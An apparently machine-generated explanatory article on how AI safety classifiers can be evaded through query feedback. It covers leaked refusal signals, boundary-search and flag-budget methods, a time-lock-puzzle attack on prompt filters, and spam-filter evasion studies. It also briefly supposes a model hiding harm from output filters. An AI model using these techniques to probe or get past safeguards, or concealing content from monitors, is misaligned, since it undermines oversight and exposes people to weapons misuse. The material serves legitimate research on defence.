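# How safety classifiers degrade when attackers get feedback from every blocked query

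## What a blocked query tells an attacker

A safety classifier is a model that checks a user's request, an AI system's answer, or both, and blocks anything it classifies as misuse. AI companies use these classifiers with their large language models, mainly to stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. The language model is usually also trained to refuse these requests, but the classifier is separate, so the company can retrain it without changing the language model.

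A jailbreak is an input written to get a guarded AI model to give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. Attackers search for both by sending inputs, called queries, to the guarded system and seeing what comes back. A query-feedback attacker uses the response to each query to choose the next one, so the filter's decisions help the attacker get past it. Spam filters and antivirus programs have faced such attackers for decades, so their history is evidence about how long an AI safeguard is likely to last.

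### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It can stop a plainly dangerous question early, but it has to predict how the model will interpret a disguised one. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, without seeing the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers exploited this limitation in a system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They had the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, so that the answer on its own seemed to be about food flavourings. The two classifiers were replaced with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request and keeps checking as the model writes. It used about 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

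Checking the output does not always add much. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev and found that the output check alone stopped 13 answers. Seven of those were answers to harmful prompts, and blocking them cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6%.

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so companies screen exchanges first with a lighter one. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple linear function of the internal activations that the guarded model computes anyway. The probe sends doubtful exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag them. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared roughly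 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two cut-offs, in which only exchanges that score between them go to the more compute-intensive model.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, calculates the error rates of a cascade that flags an input only when both stages flag it. If the first stage catches a share η₁ of harmful inputs and wrongly flags a share φ₁ of harmless ones, the second has rates η₂ and φ₂, and their mistakes are independent, then the pair catches η₁η₂ and wrongly flags φ₁φ₂. For example, if the first stage catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%, and the second catches 99% and wrongly flags 1%, the pair catches 98% and wrongly flags 0.05%. The cascade removes nearly all the false alarms but misses a few more harmful inputs, because an attacker needs to fool only one stage.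 The benefit shrinks when both stages make mistakes on the same inputs, as they tend to when they come from the same model family, which is one reason to build them differently. Cunningham and colleagues found a weaker correlation between the scores of the probe and an external classifier than between those of two external classifiers.

### The threshold

Most classifiers compute a score s(x) for an input x, and the system blocks x when s(x) ≥ τ, a threshold the operator picks. The inputs whose score is exactly τ form the decision boundary. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless queries that the classifier blocks. In the Jev experiments, one change of settings cut refusals of harmless prompts by 6.8 percentage points but raised the share of harmful prompts answered by 3.2 points.

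In practice, developers often set the false positive rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and then measured how many attacks it caught. Small percentages matter because traffic is so large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives refusal rates on harmless queries of 0.38% for the company's first system and 0.05% for the newer one. On ten million harmless queries a day, the first system would wrongly refuse 38,000 and the newer one 5,000.

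Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model released that June, calls this band of requests a "safety margin". As a result, fewer dangerous requests get through, and an attacker who only just gets past the classifier does so with a request that was unlikely to do harm.

The boundary between blocked and allowed queries changes as developers update their safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported bypass of Fable 5 and accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. In August, it updated its biology safeguards to intervene less often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which the system hands a query to a less capable model, by about 85% in testing.

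### What comes back with a block

An attacker who sees a block learns at least that the query was blocked. This yes-or-no feedback, which computer scientists also call "hard-label" or "decision-based", carries at most one bit per query, and often far less. If a filter stops 99 attempts in 100, the outcome of the next attempt provides about 0.08 of a bit, since the attacker could have guessed it. Only a query so near the decision boundary that a block and an answer are equally likely provides a full bit, which is why attackers want to find the boundary and stay there. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in June 2026, when it explained why it had at first hidden one of Fable 5's safeguards from users: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

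The wording of a refusal helps an attacker narrow down its cause. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, a refusal from the Claude API names the policy area that triggered the classifier, such as "cyber" or "bio", and adds a sentence of explanation. Developers need this information when a legitimate request fails, but it also shows an attacker which aspect of a request to change. In 2025, the API also returned refusals in three forms, depending on their source, so a caller could use the format to tell some layers of the defence apart.

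An attacker learns much more from a score than from a bare block, because scores can show progress among queries that all fail. If a change lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, the attacker knows it helped, even though both queries were blocked. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a service for developers that returns a probability score and a severity score in each harm category, even for a blocked answer. Google says the scores are rounded to one decimal place, but its sample output shows eight. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a coarser, four-level scale from "safe" to "high". Both are general content filters for harms such as hate speech and harassment, and developers use the ratings to tune their own products. Anthropic's refusals for biology and cybersecurity include a category but no score, so attackers don't get the most informative feedback on some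 of the most dangerous requests.

A block can also reveal which stage it came from. Google uses separate codes for a blocked prompt and a blocked answer, and Microsoft reports results for the two separately. Anthropic's refusals can arrive before any output or partway through it. From a block on the output, the attacker learns that the request passed the input check and that the model began to comply. Suppose a random disguise beats the input check one time in 100, and a random way of phrasing the answer beats the output check one time in 100. An attacker who sees only "blocked" needs about 10,000 tries on average to get both right at once. If the attacker can see which check fired, they can find a disguise that works, keep it, and then search for a phrasing, which takes about 200 tries in total.

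Response time is a less obvious source of information for an attacker. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer from a suspicious user while it runs extra checks. If the checks pass, the answer starts late; otherwise, no text appears. A slow answer therefore suggests that the query looked suspicious but passed, which an answer at normal speed would not reveal. OpenAI tells users about the possible delay in a help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, and adds that a notice of a check does not by itself mean they broke the rules.

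Warnings and bans come last. OpenAI emails a warning to organisations that repeatedly reach its high-risk thresholds and, if the requests continue, cuts off their access to the model, usually after seven days. Some of its products have also shown users a notice that, in OpenAI's published wording, cites "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". A flag is a classifier's decision that a query is harmful, whether or not the user is told. These messages confirm to an attacker that the provider counts flags over time, but they give little help in finding a way past the classifier. A warning that comes after a hundred queries doesn't identify which ones caused it, and a ban removes the account the attacker was using.

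### Search, spread and drift

A filter can become less effective in three different ways. One is search, in which an attacker optimises against a fixed filter. The classifier does not change, so its accuracy on last month's test set would be the same, but the attacker has moved to inputs that the test set did not contain. Filters can stay fixed for a long time. For example, Google does not update its configurable content filter for a model version it has already released, so any boundary an attacker maps remains accurate for the life of that version.

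Once a search succeeds, someone posts or sells the bypass, and people who could never have found it can use it. Only one person has to do the search, so the average effort per attacker is a poor guide to safety. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this with a criterion called "discoverability", meaning how easily someone can obtain the technique. It also scores how many distinct tasks the technique works for. A universal jailbreak is the most useful kind to share because people with different aims can use it.

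Concept drift is a classifier's loss of accuracy as its inputs move away from its training data, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, users might start pasting in longer documents, or a new product might send a new kind of request. Harmless traffic can drift too, which shows up as more false positives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests for one such shift by measuring false positives on ordinary long-context traffic that appears in neither the training nor the validation data.

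Attackers' searches, copies of known bypasses, and drift need different remedies. Returning less feedback slows a search but does nothing about drift. Retraining on a reported bypass stops copies of it but leaves the next attacker with the same sources of feedback. A laboratory attack on a frozen classifier measures only the effect of search, whereas a falling catch rate in a deployed spam filter may come from any mixture of the three.

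### How to measure durability

The simplest measure is queries to first success, the number of inputs an attacker sends until one gets through. Flags to first success counts only the flagged queries before that point. It can be much lower, because an attacker who experiments mostly with innocuous text may send thousands of queries and have few of them flagged. Where flags lead to bans, the attacker runs out of allowed flags before running out of queries.

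Attackers spend money on accounts, computing and labour, and sometimes on the blocked queries themselves. Anthropic bills for refusals in three of its five categories, including biology, even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It doesn't bill for cybersecurity refusals when there is no output. The company charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, since otherwise it would be billing honest users for its own mistakes.

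Time to repair is the time between discovering a bypass and having a filter that stops it. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June 2026. By 30 June, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which gives a rough figure of at most 18 days from the order to the repair. The model was offline in between, so the interval is weak evidence of how long a bypass keeps working while a service stays online.

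These numbers depend on what counts as success. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" only when a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions and they score each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They report the number of these vulnerabilities found per thousand queries and the hours each one took. The same filter will look much weaker in a study that counts any unblocked answer as a success.

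### A filter that stops 99% of attempts

Suppose a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^n. The table compares this filter with one that stops 99.9% of attempts.

| Attempts | At least one success, 99% filter | At least one success, 99.9% filter |
|---|---|---|
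| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 69 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

An attacker needs an average of 100 queries to get a first success against the weaker filter, and 99 of them are flagged. The stronger filter's miss rate is ten times lower, so the average rises to 1,000. That may be enough to deter a person typing by hand, but a script can send a thousand queries without much trouble if nobody closes the account.

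An attacker who learns from feedback does better than the formula predicts. Suppose a bypass depends on seven yes-or-no choices about how to phrase a request, all of which must be right. Random guesses succeed one time in 128, so the filter stops 99.2% of them. If the attacker can see a score that falls whenever a choice is corrected, they can start from any guess, change one choice at a time, and keep only the changes that lower the score. This takes at most eight queries. If they can see only whether each query was blocked, they can't tell which individual choices are right, and trying the combinations one by one takes about 64 queries on average. But they can then reuse the winning combination for the next request, whereas under the formula every new success would take another hundred or so queries.

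Real text is harder for attackers to work with than seven switches. They can't try every possible edit, the effects of edits interact, and an edit may lower the score by removing the harmful content the attacker wanted.

Attackers can also do worse than the formula predicts when their attempts resemble one another. Suppose 90% of techniques never work against a given filter and the other 10% work one time in ten, so the average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who picks one technique at random and tries 69 variations on it has about a 10% chance of getting through, compared with the 50% the formula gives. A long run of failures most likely means that the technique never works against that filter, so switching to a different one would help the attacker more than trying another 300 variations. Whenever success rates vary between techniques and the attacker sticks to one chosen at random,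 the chance of at least one success in n tries is never higher than the formula gives for the average rate.

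## What theory says about the number of queries evasion takes

A blocked query is useful to an attacker only if it helps them choose the next one, and how useful it is depends on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. Computer scientists have studied this since 2004, mostly with spam filters in mind. For some simple filters, they have proved how many queries an attacker needs to get through with only small changes to their message, and the number ranges from a handful to more than anyone could send.

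### When both sides know everything

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer can change a message x to x′ at a cost W(x, x′), for example one unit for each added word. Getting a spam message delivered is worth a fixed amount, 20 units in the paper's experiments, so the spammer alters a message only if some change that gets it past the filter has a cost below that amount. The filter's operator gains from right decisions and loses from wrong ones, losing 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much from blocking a legitimate message as from letting spam through.

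The filter in the game is naive Bayes. It weights each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can compute the easiest set of changes that brings the total under the threshold. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, but an approximate method took about half a second per email in the slowest of three scenarios.

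The filter's designer can then work backwards. For every incoming message x′, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

A message padded with innocent words now counts as likely spam, because that is how a spammer would have disguised it.

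Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them legitimate and 481 spam. With the lowest penalty for false positives, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93. False positives also fell from two to none, because a spammer in this model seldom sends a message unaltered, so one that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the recovery was less complete, with the ordinary filter missing 408 messages and the improved one 164.

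These results assume complete information. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows every weight in the filter without sending test messages, so the model contains no queries. The filter's designer also knows which disguise the spammer will choose. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The spammer overused certain innocent words, retraining made those words suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and the next retraining made them innocent again. The researchers proved that a stable pair of strategies exists when each possible alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open.

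They also explained why methods for handling concept drift don't solve the problem. Those methods allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the filter.

### Learning enough to get through

The 481 missed messages show what an attacker can do with perfect knowledge. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker without that knowledge needs to do nearly as well. Their attacker knows which features of a message the filter uses, but not how it weighs them, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. The attacker can submit messages with any combination of features and learn whether the filter blocks each one.

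The attacker also has an ideal message xᵃ, the one that would sell the most, and pays for every departure from it:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The goal is the cheapest message that the filter allows. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method finds that message for every filter in the class, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. Polynomial growth means growth like n or n², as opposed to doubling with each extra feature. If the method guarantees only a cost within a factor k of the minimum, the class is k-learnable.

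The attacker starts with a message the filter allows and uses queries to find an allowed message that is still worth sending. The same is true with a safety classifier, since it allows any harmless question.

A linear filter blocks a message when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > T, where the w's are weights and T is a threshold. Suppose first that the features can take any value. Lowd and Meek's method starts from a blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match an allowed message, until the filter's answer flips. This takes at most n queries, and the messages just before and after the flip differ in a single feature. By repeatedly halving the gap between them, the attacker gets as close to the boundary as they like. They then move each of the other features until the answer flips again. Features with larger weights need smaller changes, so the attacker can work out the relative weights from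 the sizes of the changes. If each unit of change to a feature carries a fixed penalty for the attacker, the evasion with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty. Lowd and Meek proved that their method's total penalty is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε above zero that the attacker chooses.

Suppose a toy filter has 100 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and an attacker with an allowed message wants to know how far each feature can rise before the filter blocks the message. For each feature, the attacker first tries 500. A block means the limit is lower and an answer means it is higher, so each query halves the range. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten queries narrow the range from 1,000 to 1. All 100 features take about 1,000 queries, and the filter blocks about 500 of them if the limits are spread evenly over the scale.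 The attacker then knows the whole filter and can design any number of messages that pass it without further testing, until the operator changes the weights.

Halving is the fastest method when a blocked query costs no more than an allowed one. If the operator bans accounts for flags, the attacker can save flags by spending queries. Creeping up from the allowed side one unit at a time costs a single flag per feature but as many as 999 queries. In general, k queries with at most d flags can distinguish C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,d) positions, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of k. For the toy filter, this gives:

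| Flags allowed per feature | Most queries per feature | Total queries, 100 features | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 99,900 | up to 100 |
| 2 | 45 | 4,500 | up to 200 |
| 3 | 19 | 1,900 | up to 300 |
| No limit | 10 | 1,000 | about 500 |

Switching from halving to a limit of two flags per feature cuts the expected number of flags by more than half but takes 4.5 times as many queries. A limit on flags alone is therefore weaker than it looks against an attacker who can make many queries, at least when the filter is this simple.

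Repeated halving doesn't work on yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features it is NP-complete even to determine whether there is any message in which changing a given feature alone would change the decision. Their method doesn't require the attacker to know this. It starts from the allowed message and undoes its differences from the ideal message one by one, as long as the filter still allows the result. It then tries to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single different one, and stops when no replacement works. If some allowed message had fewer than half as many changes as the final one, at least one of its changes would lower the score by more than some two of the attacker's changes combined, so another replacement would still be possible. The final message therefore has at most twice as many changes as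 the best possible one, provided the attacker minds every change equally. In Lowd and Meek's own trial on spam filters, the results stayed well within that limit.

A polynomial number of queries can still be large. With 100 features and 20 changes remaining, there are 190 pairs of changes to remove and 80 features to try in place of each pair, so one pass over the replacements can take 15,200 queries.

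Some filters resist this kind of search altogether. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that allows exactly two messages. The attacker has one and wants to find the other, but every wrong guess is blocked, and a block doesn't indicate which features to change. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. The search is very hard because the attacker can predict nearly every answer in advance and so learns little from each one. Nobody would use such a filter, though, because it blocks almost everything.

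### What one answer is worth

Information theory puts a number on this predictability. If an attacker expects a block with probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The expected information from a block-or-allow response is 1 bit when the probability of a block is 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9, 0.08 at 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.999. This probability is the attacker's estimate for that particular query, which may be very different from the filter's overall block rate.

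In the toy search, finding one position among 1,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. A query that halves the range is equally likely to be blocked or answered, so it provides a full bit, and ten such queries are enough. If every query had a 99% chance of being blocked, the attacker would need at least 123 on average, and about 870 at 99.9%.

The average doesn't show how much the two possible answers differ in the information they carry. At p = 0.99, a block carries 0.01 bits and a pass carries 6.6. An attacker therefore learns little from a long run of blocks and a lot from one success. After that success, they have a message on each side of the boundary and can start halving the distance between the two. So even if the first success takes many flags, the second may take fewer.

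H(p) is only an upper limit on what the attacker learns about the boundary. If a filter decided by coin toss, every answer would carry a full bit of information, but none of it would be about the boundary. This is part of the case for randomised filters. Accidental noise has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose each answer in the toy search has a 10% chance of being wrong. The attacker would get ten correct answers in a row only 35% of the time, and one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range. A 10% error rate leaves 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits per query, so the minimum roughly doubles from about 10 queries to about 19, but the search is still possible.

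In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) ran attacks on seven language models and estimated how much information each response carried about whether the attack had succeeded. For attacks that adapted to the responses, the number of queries needed was inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query. Attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about 1,000 queries. This fell to about 100 when they could also see the probabilities the model gave to each word or word fragment, and to a few dozen when they could see the model's full reasoning. Attacks that only kept paraphrasing a fixed request needed far more queries and made little use of the extra information.

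These figures don't apply directly to a safety classifier that returns only a block. They come from attacks on the models themselves, and they cover attempts to extract hidden instructions and deleted text as well as jailbreaks. Kaneko and Baldwin also counted a jailbreak as successful if an automated moderation tool put the response in any harmful category, a much more lenient standard than Cunningham and colleagues used.

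Their theorem is less reliable than their measurements. It puts the minimum number of queries at log₂(1/ε)/I, where I is the number of bits leaked per query and ε is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate. Suppose the attacker wants to learn one fact that is equally likely to be true or false, and a single query reveals it with certainty. Then I is 1 and one query is enough for any ε, but the formula gives a minimum of ten when ε = 0.001.

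### Evading a filter without mapping it

By the end of the toy search, the attacker has measured every weight in the filter, which is more than they need to get a message through. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) proved in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that evasion can take far fewer queries than learning the boundary for a much larger family of filters, those whose blocked or allowed region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a ball but not a doughnut. The family includes all linear filters, and also anomaly detectors that allow whatever falls inside a sphere around normal traffic.

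Mapping the boundary of an arbitrary convex region takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but finding a nearly optimal evasion often doesn't. Suppose the blocked region is convex and a disguise's penalty is the sum of the penalties for its separate changes, as in Lowd and Meek's model. The attacker sets a limit on the total penalty and tries using all of it on one feature at a time, in each direction, which takes 2n queries for n features. These queries are the corners of a diamond-shaped region that contains every disguise within the limit. If the filter blocks all the corners, it blocks the whole diamond, because the blocked region is convex, and the attacker has to raise the limit. If one corner gets through, the attacker has a working evasion and tries a lower limit.

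With 100 features, there are 200 corners to check. If the attacker initially knows only that the smallest change that evades the filter has a size between 1 and 1,000, ten rounds of halving find that size to within 1%, so the search takes at most 2,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues' improved version lowers the worst case to about 1,600. They also proved that no method can guarantee success against every filter with a convex blocked region in fewer than 100 queries.

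The basic search is easy to notice because each round ends as soon as one query gets through. Ten rounds produce at most ten allowed queries, so an attacker who uses all 2,000 is flagged at least 1,990 times. Nelson and colleagues deliberately left covertness out of their model, and noted that searching outward from the message the attacker really wants to send makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

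When the allowed region is the convex one, the method uses random walks through that region to find the message closest to the one the attacker wants to send. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features, so 100 features take around ten billion. The method counts as efficient in complexity theory, but nobody could run it against a commercial service.

How the model prices a disguise matters as much as the shape of the filter. If the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal message instead of the sum of the changes, and the blocked region is convex, then any method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. To get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, the attacker needs at least

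((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((n − 2)/2) queries.

For 100 features, this is about 1.3 million queries to get within a factor of two of the minimum cost and about 2 × 10³⁷ to get within 10%. But an attacker who will settle for ten times the minimum cost can use the diamond search, which takes only a couple of thousand queries. The exponential bound is therefore unlikely to protect AI models, since people looking for dangerous help have little reason to care whether their jailbreak has the minimum cost.

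### How unpredictable the boundary is

Lowd and Meek, like Nelson and colleagues, mainly looked for methods guaranteed to work for the attacker. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for guarantees that protect the defender. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows what kind of data the classifier handles, the right answer for every input, and the algorithm that trained the classifier. The attacker lacks only the training examples and any random numbers used in training. After sending q yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering each possible input by a small amount. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could cause.

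The bound comes from counting. Each answer has two possible values, so q queries can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different plans. Now consider all the classifiers that the training algorithm might have produced from different samples of data, and let s be the largest share of them that any single plan defeats. Then 2^q plans defeat at most a share 2^q × s. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ therefore needs

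q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If no plan defeats more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of success needs at least 20 queries. To guarantee that the attacker needs 1,000 queries, the defender would have to ensure that no plan defeats more than about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers.

Głuch and Urbanke compare two classifiers on a task where the data lie along two parallel lines, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its boundary bends according to where the examples fell, so finding one stretch of it helps little in finding the next. The number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier trained on the same data has a straight boundary, which the attacker can locate by finding two points on it, however many examples there were.

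They also found that for a broad class of training methods, a more accurate classifier has a higher bound. But the gain is small. If the share of inputs open to attack stays the same, the error rate has to halve for each query added to the bound.

The bound in this theorem depends on how differently classifiers trained on different samples would treat the attacker's inputs. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a safety classifier with billions of them doesn't necessarily have a very unpredictable boundary. If one disguise works against half of the possible classifiers, the bound is a single query. An attacker who has the training data as well as the training method, or a copy of the finished classifier, can find its mistakes on their own computer without sending any queries.

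### Filters weaker than the model they guard

In the work on queries, an attacker needs time to find inputs that a filter gets wrong. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models an attacker can produce such inputs at will, and that no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can stop them. Companies usually build filters that are this much faster. They add that if a filter were as powerful as the model, it could replace the model, but one would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

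The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. In a version the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the solver has to square a number a great many times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to skip most of the work. Cryptographers believe nobody else can, but have not proved it.

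The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request inside a harmless-looking prompt. To do this, the attacker runs a text-generating program, which normally uses random numbers to choose each next word, and replaces those numbers with the encrypted material, which looks just as random. The resulting prompt is statistically almost the same as an innocent one. The model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle, so it can block these prompts only about as often as it blocks innocent ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 999 attacks in 1,000 would get through on the first try, and retraining the filter on the blocked prompts would not help.

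Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may be contrived. Someone would have to build it to look for hidden puzzles and obey the instructions inside them. The model would also need to know exactly which program the attacker used to write innocent text, whereas real users' prompts don't come from any one known program. They argue, however, that weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that people had thought of as a theoretical edge case. The argument has some merit, because a request in a code that the model can read and a small filter can't would exploit the same gap between model and filter without a time-lock puzzle. But a proof that one specially built model can't be protected doesn't show how often such a gap appears in the models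 that companies sell.

The theorem is also limited to filters that read the prompt without access to the model's internals. It doesn't cover output classifiers, which read the answer after the model has decrypted the request, or the probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which reads the model's internal activations.

Ball and colleagues separately show that an output filter can fail if the harm in the answer is hard to recognise, even if the filter reads both the prompt and the answer and has more computing time than the model. In their construction, the model hides a time-lock puzzle in its answer, and the harm becomes apparent only when someone solves it. This result is more relevant to an untrustworthy model than to an ordinary user looking for weapons advice, who needs an answer they can read. The theorems establish that no outside filter can protect every possible model, which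 is narrower than the paper's conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model.

### Why the theorems don't carry over to language

Language classifiers are harder to search than the theorems of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues imply. The searches in both papers depend on setting each feature separately, but an attacker who writes to a chatbot controls only words, which the classifier turns into thousands of numbers that all change together. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is a linear function, like the filters Lowd and Meek's theorem covers, but its inputs are the model's activations, which the attacker can't set directly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to find a genuine message that produces the desired features, which is generally difficult. Convexity is also hard to apply to text, because there is no obvious message halfway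 between a request in English and the same request in French, and the blocked region may consist of many separate patches.

Other assumptions fail in the attacker's favour. Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, and Nelson and colleagues all penalise the attacker for moving away from an ideal message. That makes some sense for a spammer, whose sales pitch gets worse with every change, but someone writing a jailbreak doesn't care what the request looks like as long as the answer is useful. The amount of text changed is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning and a complete rewrite may preserve it. Głuch and Urbanke's lower bound applies only to attackers who make small changes and need to succeed on at least half of the vulnerable inputs. An attacker who can write anything and needs only one success could get through with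 fewer queries than the bound requires.

The query theorems also assume that the filter stays the same during the search and answers every query, but a company can retrain its classifier or close the attacker's account partway through. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether what an attacker learns about a classifier today will still be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues left open whether their search would work against a filter that adapts as the attacker queries it. Dalvi and colleagues let the filter change, but only between rounds, and their spammer faces no penalty for getting caught.

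Because some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, nobody can calculate from the theorems how many queries a deployed filter will withstand, or even say whether the toy figure of 1,000 is too high or too low. The lower bound would give a number if someone knew s, the share of possible classifiers that the best single plan defeats. To estimate s, a company would have to train many versions of its classifier and attack all of them. Even then, the result would cover only the filter, and a jailbreak also has to work on the model. A disguise heavy enough to fool the classifier may leave the model unable to understand the request, or able to give only a vague answer, and none of the query theorems accounts for attempts that fail this way.

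## Experiments that attacked spam and malware classifiers

Since 2004, researchers have attacked real spam filters and malware detectors, or close copies of them, and measured what it took to evade them. The experiments differ mainly in whether the attacker saw nothing, a yes-or-no answer, or a score. Most of the malware studies also had to check that a file still worked after the changes that got it past the detector, a requirement that the query theorems don't include.

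### Attackers who got no feedback

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he tried in 2004 on POPFile, a spam filter that learns from its user's own mail. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, using no feedback from the filter. Only one in 2,500 of the altered messages (0.04%) got through.

Guessing words more carefully improved the attack without feedback. In a 2004 mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, he reported collecting uncommon words that appeared near his email address on public pages. His filter associated about 40% of them only with legitimate mail. This worked less well than his attack with feedback, but he considered it practical.

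According to Graham-Cumming's review of other experiments, Greg Wittel and Felix Wu found in 2004 that adding 50 common English words to a spam message would get it past the SpamBayes filter but not past another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which most such filters rely on.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum-entropy filter's weights are chosen to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then calculated from the weights how many words a spammer would have to add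 to get half of the blocked spam through.

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their messages with them. Common English words got spam past the filters, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them. Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam worked best, with as few as 112 needed against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. But a spammer without feedback wouldn't know which ordinary text to take them from. News articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, which took 735 words to get past.

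### Attackers who saw yes or no

In his second attack on POPFile, Graham-Cumming put a remote image in each message so he could see when one reached the inbox. He used the results to train a second filter on the words he had added. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam through. If random words succeeded as rarely as in the first attack, only about four of the 10,000 messages reached the inbox, which would explain why he needed so many. He called the attack impractical and noted that a mail program can defeat it by not loading remote images.

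Lowd and Meek found a way to learn from nearly every message. As in the method behind their theorem, the attacker first finds a barely blocked message, one that would get through if a single word were changed. The attacker then adds each candidate word to it in turn, and any word that gets the message through is a good one.

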